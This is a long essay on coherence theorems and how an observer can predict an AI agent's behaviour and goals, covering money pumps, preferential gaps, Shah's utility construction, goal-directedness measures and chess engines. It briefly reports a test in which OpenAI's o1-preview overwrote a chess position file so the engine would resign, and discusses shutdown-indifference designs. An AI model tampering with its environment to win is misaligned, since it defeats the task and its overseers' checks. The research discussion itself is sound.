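Bales, whose paper rejects the bolder claim about maximisers, gives an example of this gap. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, just like the traveller. If it votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan that sat out the first vote always wins. Anyone who knows the three rankings can predict this, and whoever sets the agenda can exploit it. Competition between companies has not eliminated majority voting. Bales suggests that such cycles do little harm in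 practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh them.

Bales also doubts that an AI would gain much from making itself immune to money pumps. Someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Such a person could often cheat the AI more easily by lying to it or by knowing more about the market, so its developers might do better to work on those weaknesses. This is a good objection to the claim that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms everywhere, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because the flaws an ordinary observer can foresee are also the ones the most people could exploit. The board is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky, since its flaw is visible, sometimes costly, and still in place.

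### Whether powerful agents will have been optimised

The third claim is the subject of a short Arbital page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, last updated in 2015. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone "strong, general optimization pressures". The practical ways of building a powerful agent may all involve such pressure, and an agent that became powerful without it would probably then optimise itself.

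The claim would be false only if both routes failed. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that developers create by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms, and then somehow prevent from modifying itself or building other agents. He thinks preventing this would be harder than creating the agent.

Bales describes a case in which self-optimisation might stop even though nobody prevents it. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor without this circle. The successor has to lose one of the three preferences. If it ends up preferring A to C, it may pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying for something worse. The original AI therefore has a reason, by its own standards, not to remove the circle, and may decide against doing so.

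Readers have also been unsure what "optimised" means. One commenter on the page guessed that "strong" means selection towards the same target over many generations, and that "general" means either pressure on many traits at once or pressure to become a general problem-solver. In a later discussion, a critic objected that known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, are already highly optimised. On this reading, Yudkowsky's exception isn't an exception. The critic would have given the claim a probability above 95%, because nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by chance, but was no longer sure what it meant.

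The dispute matters less to an observer who considers one flaw at a time. Programmers have made Dijkstra's algorithm very good at finding the shortest route on a given map, so a driver shouldn't expect to spot a shorter one on that map. But nothing in that work would make the algorithm account for a road that closed this morning. The observer needs to know whether the pressures on the agent would have penalised the particular flaw. An agent that is superb in the situations its makers tested may keep obvious flaws that appear only in other situations. To be predictable, the flaw must also be systematic rather than random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates systematic from random errors in current AI models.

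### The loopholes Yudkowsky accepts

Some incoherence may do the agent no harm, so removing it wouldn't be worth even a tiny amount of computing. A human could predict this kind of flaw but couldn't use it to make the agent waste resources or to bring about a result the agent likes less. A chess engine's style can likewise be predictable without helping an opponent beat it.

Some kinds of optimisation might also fail to remove a particular flaw. For example, developers who penalise an AI heavily for using computing time may produce one that tolerates mistakes because avoiding them would incur a larger penalty. Yudkowsky adds that the flaw will persist only if the agent itself is willing to keep it, since otherwise the agent will repair it.

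Yudkowsky thinks it very likely that at least some highly optimised minds would look systematically incoherent to humans, because there are so many possible designs for a mind. This is a claim about what could exist, so it gives an observer little reason to think that the agent they are observing has such a design.

He also allows that something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, since humans have not been looking for very long. An agent that used it might do better by violating the axioms. But an observer could predict a specific mistake only if they knew the better theory and following it led to something like the taxi loop. Otherwise, they might just find that the maximiser model kept failing and not know why.

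Yudkowsky therefore advises against predicting that advanced agents in general will be incoherent in some specific, visible way. He also advises against relying on an agent's coherence in a plan for building AI safely, unless the plan has other safeguards.

### What the coherence theorems prove

To support the link between incoherence and loss, Yudkowsky appeals to "a powerful family of theorems". In his account, they show that an agent will behave destructively unless its choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley goes through the results that people usually cite:

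| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to losses or dominated choices |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well | The same link |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can offer bets that guarantee a loss to any agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability | Any limit on preferences |
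| Complete class theorem | An agent avoids dominated policies exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One replied with a short proof that if an agent names a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only circles, which is far from showing that the agent has a utility function. The two ended up mostly agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. The substantive issue was completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

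Thornley argues that completeness isn't trivial, even though an agent always ends up choosing something, because there are two ways to have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

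A money pump can exploit such an agent. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which it doesn't like any less. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it likes no less than the album, and ends up a dollar poorer. Its preferences didn't force it to make both swaps, though, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump of this kind. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as they aren't inconsistent in other ways and the agent knows what trades are coming and can plan for them.

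The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which relies on the principle that only options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley's rule breaks this principle because the agent must consider what it has already refused. Thornley argues that the principle can support a prediction about AI only if it describes how advanced systems behave, and a system that benefits from remembering its refusals has good reason to remember them.

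### What a gap does to the observer's model

Thornley's argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about foreseeable losses, since an agent that follows the rule has no such losses. But it casts doubt on the last step, which is to infer that an observer who can foresee no such losses should treat the agent as a maximiser.

Suppose that an observer offers the agent a single swap, with no trades to follow. The agent refuses to give up the egg for the album plus a dollar, and when it holds the album instead, it refuses to give that up for the egg plus a dollar. No fixed utility function that always values an extra dollar fits both refusals, because the first would mean that the egg is worth more to the agent than the album, and the second would mean the opposite. An observer who has seen this pattern can expect it again, and will predict the agent better than one who insists on the maximiser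 model. The refusals don't leave the agent worse off by its own standards, so there is no reason for optimisation to remove them.

Preferential gaps are a good candidate for a relevant case in which the last step would fail, though Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of none. They are relevant because Thornley has proposed giving them to AI systems so that an AI won't make an effort to prevent or cause its own shutdown. A maximiser would usually have some preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, while an AI with a suitable gap would not give up even a little to influence it.

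Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for predicting AI behaviour, but finds that no one has produced one for continuity, another of the axioms. An AI that counts some disaster as infinitely bad will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, or a risk of one in a trillion. If the loss were a finite amount *D*, a maximiser would stop paying once the risk fell below one penny divided by *D*. The AI never suffers a guaranteed loss, and may consider the payments worthwhile. An observer who knows how the AI values the disaster can again predict a departure from ordinary expected utility without having found a mistake.

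### Whether agents would fill the gaps themselves

*Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. This reversed Wentworth's earlier view that such agents need not be doing anything wrong. In the example, John and David share a pizza and change its topping only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. So they won't switch from mushroom to anchovy, because John objects, or from anchovy to pepperoni, because David does.

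The two can do better with a contract. Suppose that on 40 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and could change to anchovy, and on the other 60 they have anchovy and could change to pepperoni. Without a contract, they eat mushroom 40 times and anchovy 60 times. Now John agrees never to block the change to anchovy, and David agrees to a random draw with a two-thirds chance of allowing the change to pepperoni. On average, 40 evenings change from mushroom to anchovy and 40 from anchovy to pepperoni, so they still eat anchovy 60 times but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 40. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever two options have a clear order and a third is comparable to neither. An agent that keeps making such improvements ends up with a utility function.

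Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their set-up is odd, because John and David ignore the future when they trade but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. If the two men also planned their trades, they could accept anchovy in the hope of moving on to pepperoni, and so might not need to complete their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the set-up still fits cases where something else shapes a short-sighted agent in advance, such as a designer, evolution, or the gradual adjustments developers make when training a neural network.

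The bounded-observer argument is about this kind of process, so the result supports the argument to some extent. If a gap makes an agent miss improvements that anyone can see, there is pressure to close it. The pressure disappears if the agent can make the same improvements by planning, or if the designer wants the gap to stay.

### When a maximiser accepts something worse

Thornley objects that an agent can avoid dominated choices without maximising expected utility. Conversely, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, presents a proof, developed with Jingni Yang, that an agent can satisfy all of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an option and a strictly better one.

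Savage's axioms require infinitely many possible states of the world, and his theory gives a probability to every set of them. These probabilities need only be finitely additive, meaning they must add up correctly for any finite number of mutually exclusive events but not necessarily for infinitely many. An agent can therefore be certain that a lottery will draw some whole number while giving each whole number a probability of zero.

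Suppose such an agent compares a fixed prize with an improved prize whose utility is higher by 1/*n* if the number *n* comes up. The improved prize is better whatever happens. But for any number *N*, the draws up to *N* have a total probability of zero, and beyond *N* the bonus is at most 1/(*N* + 1). The difference in expected utility therefore satisfies

$$0\le EU(\text{improved})-EU(\text{fixed})\le\frac{1}{N+1}\quad\text{for every }N$$

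The only number that fits is zero, so the agent is indifferent. Economists had known of examples like this since the 1990s. The new theorem shows that the problem arises for every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms if the states can be listed one by one. With a further axiom of set theory, the theorem also covers larger sets of states. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, also derives such ties from Savage's axioms.

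The theorem shows that a coherent agent can still pick something worse, but this hardly affects an observer's forecasts. The post's author describes the result as "Not a money pump", since an indifferent agent need not make the bad trade. The problem disappears if the probabilities add up correctly over infinite lists, as they do in most applied work, though Savage's theory then no longer covers every set of states. It also can't arise when each option has only finitely many possible outcomes, because the improvement then has some smallest size *d* on an event with some probability *p* above zero, so expected utility rises by at least *pd*. A physical machine can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, so a club player will never see one make this mistake.

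### A pressure of unknown strength

The AI researcher Katja Grace took a middle position before Thornley and Bales published their criticisms. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) replies to the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace argues that incoherence gives someone a reason to change the agent, though no theorem guarantees that the change will happen. The agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent rivals may beat it.

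In one of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. Someone watching could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently each time, it has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple is likely to drive off once they sort out what they want.

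Grace expects that agents which become more coherent will mostly keep roughly the same goals and pursue them with less waste. But nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Grace cautions against giving this too much weight, because engineered machines have quickly achieved things that took evolution far longer. Bales mentions evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do, perhaps because an agent with more detailed preferences has more chances to be inconsistent. If so, making an agent more capable could create new flaws while removing old ones.

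AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, gives a rough list of conditions for an agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem, and the likely loss must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The agent must also be able to change its own preferences and see the loss as a reason to do so. An agent that spent $150 on three taxi rides might instead decide that each ride was worth $50. Without these conditions, the pressure to change may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

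Similar conditions apply to an agent's makers, and an observer can sometimes check whether they hold. Stockfish's developers play versions of the engine against each other, so they can detect a habit that loses games. They care about losing, and they can rewrite the code. A club player therefore has good reason to think that the developers have already removed any habit that loses games and that the player could spot. Someone with Allais preferences stands to lose two cents in a situation that will probably never arise, so an observer should expect those preferences to last. The members of a divided board may fully understand their voting cycle and still have no better way to decide. An observer who knows their rankings should then predict the cycle.

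## Which utility function: keeping the model from fitting everything

An observer who expects no foreseeable mistakes from an agent still has to say what the agent is trying to achieve. "It maximises expected utility" leaves this completely open, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action *a* for every possible history *h* of events so far, and define

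$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the policy takes action }a\text{ after history }h\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, which is the most any behaviour could collect, so it maximises this function. The construction also works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Nobody can exploit these agents either, since it is hard to say what would be a loss for a twitching robot.

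The formula needs a small change if the agent's own actions can end the process. Suppose the policy is to twitch twice and then switch off, which earns a total reward of 3. An agent that skips the switch-off gets 2 for the twitches, 0 for the skipped step, and 1 for each later step at which it follows the policy again, so it is ahead after two such steps. Rewarding the agent only while its whole history agrees with the policy fixes this. An earlier version of the construction, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), already works this way, rewarding the agent if and only if its history belongs to a chosen set.

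To write down *U*, the observer must already know the policy. Suppose they have seen the robot make ten twitches, some left and some right, and want to predict the eleventh. One utility function that fits the record perfectly rewards twitching left next, and another that fits it equally well rewards twitching right. "It will look like a maximiser to us" is therefore true of every possible robot, so it doesn't help the observer predict what this one will do. A club player who expects Stockfish to win is assuming that its utility function rewards winning.

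Shah accepts that an agent that already has beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes can use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to choose between gambles. But someone watching the agent sees only one history happen, and can always put that history at the top of the ranking. Shah also accepts that people may well build AI systems that pursue goals, but that prediction needs evidence about people.

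Grace objects that Shah's argument concerns only what is logically possible. Even if every behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility, some behaviours may be much more likely than others once an agent has removed its inconsistencies. As with the gym membership, an agent whose real preferences conflict also has a reason to change, even if an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Both points are sound, but to use them an observer needs some idea of which preferences agents tend to have.

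### States, histories and what anyone might care about

One way to restrict the utility function is to limit what it can depend on. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who mostly sides with Shah, contrasts preferences over states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, with preferences over trajectories, which are whole histories. The traveller who spends $150 on taxis and ends up back in Berkeley looks irrational if only states count, because the same city with less money is a worse state. If trajectories count, the traveller may have wanted to ride round in a circle. Grace similarly argues that an airline hasn't money-pumped a holidaymaker by selling them a flight to Paris and a flight home.

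Restricting utility to states rules out some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation. For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms every day and turns on either a red or a blue lamp in each. Its task is to make the lamps match, in either colour. Let *r*<sub>2</sub> be the reward for its choice in the second room. Two red lamps must earn more than red followed by blue, so *r*<sub>2</sub>(red) > *r*<sub>2</sub>(blue). Two blue lamps must earn more than blue followed by red, so *r*<sub>2</sub>(blue) > *r*<sub>2</sub>(red). No reward satisfies both conditions unless the robot's situation includes a memory of the first lamp. The paper also gives an efficient method for checking whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment.

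But this restriction excludes sensible goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No one could tell from a snapshot of the world whether the author had succeeded, since the records may be lost or forged. Shah suggested someone who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

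The restriction also has gaps. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are now older and remember the taxi rides. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting its preferences. And if the observer must also guess the agent's beliefs, some strange belief will justify almost any action. An observer can close these gaps by ignoring trivial differences between states and ruling out widespread indifference and unreasonable beliefs. But Ngo argues that the conclusion then rests on the observer's judgement rather than on the mathematics.

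Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory, suggested a principled way to decide which differences are trivial. Two histories belong in the same group if no optimisation process that is likely to exist would distinguish between them, and utility depends only on the group. No such process would distinguish between a robot twitching left-right-right and right-left-right, so under this rule no utility function can single out the sequence that the robot actually follows. An observer can say at most that the robot's goal is to twitch somehow, which doesn't help them predict the next twitch. A difference of $150 isn't trivial, because many such processes would distinguish between histories that differ by that amount.

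Ngo replied that this makes the argument depend on facts about which goals to expect, and that talk of coherence then adds little. The reply matters less for the bounded-observer argument, which relies on such facts from the start because a process can remove only the flaws it penalises. For example, developers who train an agent by grading the results of its actions will mark it down for running in circles, even if some utility function favours circles. An observer who knows what the developers graded knows something about the agent's likely goal. Bales similarly suggests that working out what goals an AI is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than modelling its decision procedure.

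### Short descriptions

Another way to exclude contrived goals is to require a short description. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez asks what program one would send somebody to help them predict the twitching robot. One program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that best satisfies a utility function which rewards exactly what the robot does. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, and Fernandez compares its explanation to "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

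For a chess program, by contrast, a maximiser can be the better model, because running the code by hand takes far longer than looking for a good move. Fernandez concludes that a system seems goal-directed to an observer when a maximiser is that observer's best model of it, and adds that a utility function and beliefs may not be strictly necessary, since something like preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world may be enough.

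Shah replied that this argument would also apply to laptops. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another reader noted that mice also count as goal-directed on this definition but aren't dangerous, and suggested that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. The laptop example also shows that an observer's best model may still be a poor one. Before relying on a goal model, the observer needs evidence that it has predicted well, not just that they have no better model.

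Physical limits rule out some policies even if we don't assume that simpler policies are more likely. If an agent receives one of two signals at each step, there are more than 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of signals after 400 steps. No physical computer could fill in a table with a separate, arbitrary response to each sequence, so a real agent has to use a shorter rule. That rule need not involve a goal, since "keep twitching" is also a short rule.

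### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea that a goal should predict behaviour into a number. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. "Entropy" here is a measure of how random a policy is. For a given utility function *U*, they consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best. At each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its degree of success. Then they find which of these model policies best predicts the agent's actual policy π, and compare it with blind guessing:

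$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Π<sub>*U*</sub> is the set of model policies, *D* runs over the agent's decisions, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information the agent has when it makes decision *D*, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options at *D*. The average is over what the agent actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

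Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. For a single decision, each model policy chooses an option with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. The best prediction comes from the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. This requires

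$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=0.8\quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta=\log 2$$

The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For blind guessing it is log ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. The same calculation gives the values for other mice:

| Chance of going towards the cheese | β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
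| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the measure as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal over pure chance. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 per decision, so an observer would typically need about 24 decisions for the evidence to favour the cheese hypothesis by 100 to 1, compared with seven for the mouse that never misses. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore still count as having a goal under this measure, as the triangle that took a roundabout route did for the observer in *Agents and Devices*.

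MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without going over a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent act at random more often, its MEG fell towards zero, both for its real goal and for the best goal that a neural network could find. In another test, they kept the agent's behaviour optimal but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each edge. The MEG for the real goal fell, because success in an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those squares. An observer who chose the goal with the highest score would have attributed a narrower goal to the agent than its real one.

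Shah's construction applies again if the observer lets the utility function depend on the agent's own actions, because any deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. They avoid the problem by having the observer choose which variables the goal may concern, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese. The score depends heavily on that choice, and a highly goal-directed agent may score close to zero if the observer overlooks what it really cares about. MEG also describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone measured it, and calculating MEG requires being able to try out other policies in the same environment. As with *Agents and Devices*, a club player couldn't do the calculation for chess.

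### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

In the table above, a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score as one that reaches it 20% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that a utility function and its negative always get the same score. The 80% mouse may want the cheese and sometimes blunder, or it may want to avoid the cheese and blunder most of the time. They mention that adding a minus sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance would separate these cases. But this assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want.

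Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely and looks for a pair that satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Knowing what an agent would do in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

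The natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing and has a fixed habit of following π.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions that π prescribes, and does so. This is Shah's construction again.
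- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always chooses the worst option by its own standards.

Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The useless explanations each add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. A realistic account of a person has to contain more, because it separates what they want from how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim that no realistic account is nearly as simple as the useless ones is a conjecture, though, which they support with informal arguments.

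Simplicity provably can't distinguish a good account of an agent's behaviour from its exact opposite. If a planner *p* and a reward *R* fit the behaviour, so do the reversed reward and a planner that reverses it back. The two reversals barely lengthen the program.

One objection is that similar reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists have found useful laws, even though someone could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally useless ways, for example by putting everything that ever happens into the laws. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't prevent an observer from predicting the agent's next action, because all of their pairs produce the same policy. But the pairs give different predictions about what would happen if the agent changed. Suppose a chess player keeps losing their queen. Lessons should help them win more often if they want to win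 and play badly, but lose faster if they want to lose and play well. An observer who hopes to help the player needs to know which is true, but can't tell from the record of games.

### What efficiency adds

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue one.

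Efficiency is an assumption of this kind, because it stops the observer from explaining an action as a mistake they predicted. It rules out explanations in which a chess player wants to win but predictably throws away the queen, or wants to lose but keeps winning. The agent's actions then become evidence about what it wants. If it passes up a plan that would clearly have served some goal, the observer has reason to doubt that the agent has that goal.

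Assuming the agent is efficient doesn't exclude the other useless explanations. An agent that wants nothing in particular is efficient whatever it does, and so is one that wants to perform exactly the actions it performs. The observer therefore needs to assume efficiency, to limit the errors they may attribute to the agent, and also restrict the utility functions, to limit the goals.

If the agent isn't efficient after all, the observer will mistake its errors for wishes. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a chess player wants to win and a 10% chance that the player has agreed to a draw. The player passes up a winning move that the observer has spotted. Someone who assumes efficiency, and is sure the move wins, must conclude that the player wanted a draw. But if a player who wants to win would miss such a move 20% of the time, the chance that this one wants to win is

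$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times1}\approx 0.64$$

so a simple oversight is still the likelier explanation.

Allowing for random errors may not be enough. Suppose the player passes up the same kind of move five times. An observer who treats the five misses as independent accidents replaces 0.2 with 0.2<sup>5</sup>, and the chance that the player wants to win drops to 0.3%. But perhaps one player in five has a blind spot for this kind of move and always misses it. Then five misses are no stronger as evidence than one, and the correct answer is still 64%. The observer who assumes independence becomes more confident in the wrong goal with each such game. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that models that treat human errors as noise have this problem, because people's mistakes are often systematic and repeated ones distort the inference.

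### Whether a chess engine wants to win

Even for chess engines, the standard example of an efficient agent, people disagree about the goal. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post from February 2026, accepts that an engine optimises winning, or some stand-in for winning, over legal chess moves, but denies that it is "trying to win" in any wider sense. The engine doesn't look for more games to win, try to annoy a human opponent, make illegal moves when it is losing, or protest if the opponent makes one. The post argues that this isn't due to a lack of intelligence, since a bigger network with more training would ignore these options too.

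Many utility functions agree with "win" when the only options are legal chess moves, but only a few of them still resemble a desire to win when the options include everything an agent could do in the world. Training on chess positions never tests how a utility function ranks those other options, so it doesn't favour these few. Any part of the network devoted to the world outside the board would also use capacity that could have improved its chess.

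The post criticises *The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of advanced AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. One reader replied that the essay predicts a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not that Stockfish itself will become dangerous. A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay confirmed this reading in the comments. The author had suggested that Yudkowsky and others expect even a chess program to become dangerous with enough optimisation, but the staff member had never heard anyone express this belief.

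According to the staff member, "Chess systems are safe because they're not very general", not because they lack goals. A chess engine has few possible outputs, so someone could list them all in advance and check that none would kill anyone. Nobody can do this for a general system. The essay used chess because many people claim that AI will never outperform humans at thinking or pursue one goal over many steps, and a chess engine already does both within its game.

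The author replied that the narrowness of the training matters, not the number of outputs the system can produce. A language model trained to play chess can output any text, but the author expects it to become good at chess without acquiring a desire to win elsewhere, because the training would not reward one. The author also complained that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" about 80 times without defining it. On the author's definition, a system has a goal if its utility function has a simple description, and "win" no longer describes a chess engine well outside the board. On a looser definition, anything that moves towards some outcome more often than away from it has a goal. The author thinks advanced AI will trivially have goals in this sense, but that we can infer little from this about what such a system will do in the long run.

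Much of this disagreement is about a word, because both sides make the same predictions about Stockfish. In MacDermott's terms, they are choosing different variables. An engine is strongly goal-directed when measured by the results of its games, but scores exactly zero when measured by how many games it gets to play, which it can't affect. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares of MIRI proposes a test that depends less on the choice of word, under which an AI "wants" something if it keeps turning back towards a target whatever obstacle it meets. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess engine passes this test against any obstacle that an opponent can create on the board, but fails it when someone unplugs the computer.

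The author and the staff member disagree about what to expect from systems with wider training. An engine's record can't settle that, because a general model isn't limited to chess moves. In a Palisade Research test quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview faced a powerful chess engine and decided to overwrite the file that stored the position, so that the engine would resign.

### Goals about actions, or about part of the world

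A May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that a capable agent can avoid exploitation without having a utility function over the whole state of the world, so it need not want as much control over the world as it can get. The axioms don't restrict what utility can be about. An agent may care only about part of the world, as a chess program does when it considers only legal moves. It may also care about its own actions, or about the past, as when someone wants never to be the first to break an agreement.

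The post's example is a trading program. Start with a reference agent *A* that does whatever makes the most profit, and give a second agent the utility function

$$U(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }A(s)\text{ is legal and }a=A(s)\\1&\text{if }A(s)\text{ is illegal and }a=\text{no trade}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *A*(*s*) is what the reference agent would do in situation *s*. The second agent trades as well as the first whenever the most profitable trade is legal, and does nothing when it isn't. It maximises a utility function and nobody can money-pump it, but it won't break the law to make more money.

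This closely resembles Shah's construction, since both reward the agent for matching a policy. But Shah's function refers to the agent's own policy, which the observer is trying to predict, while this one refers to a policy the observer can already predict from a simple goal. Utility functions over actions are therefore informative when the observer can describe the actions without first watching the agent.

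The post acknowledges that such agents may be harder to build. Developers can measure profit every day, whereas a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post suggests a rough upper limit of double the cost, because developers could train an unrestricted agent and then train another to copy it except where it breaks the rules. This wouldn't help if the unrestricted agent was dangerous enough to do serious harm before anyone copied it, and some rules, such as "don't deceive us", may be very hard to check. The post also predicts that companies will prefer restricted agents for ordinary work, because an agent that might do anything for profit is a risk to its owner. The axioms don't settle any of these claims about training, cost and demand.

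The trading program shows how a faultless agent can look flawed to an observer who assumes the wrong utility function. Suppose that the most profitable trade is legal on 90 days out of 100. On those days the program makes that trade, as would an agent that wants only profit or one that wants as much profit as the law allows. On the other ten days, the profit-only agent would break the law and the law-abiding agent would make the best legal trade, but the program makes no trade. An observer who had settled on "as much profit as the law allows" would see the program give up money on each of those ten days and could predict that it would do so again, even though it made no mistake by its own utility function.

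## What games show about strong players and weaker observers

A club player who expects to lose to Stockfish at ordinary chess is almost never wrong, so the result hardly tests the bounded-observer argument. The prediction is less certain when the engine gives odds, meaning it starts without some of its pieces. Chess players use odds to make games between unequal players worth playing.

### How much material makes up for skill

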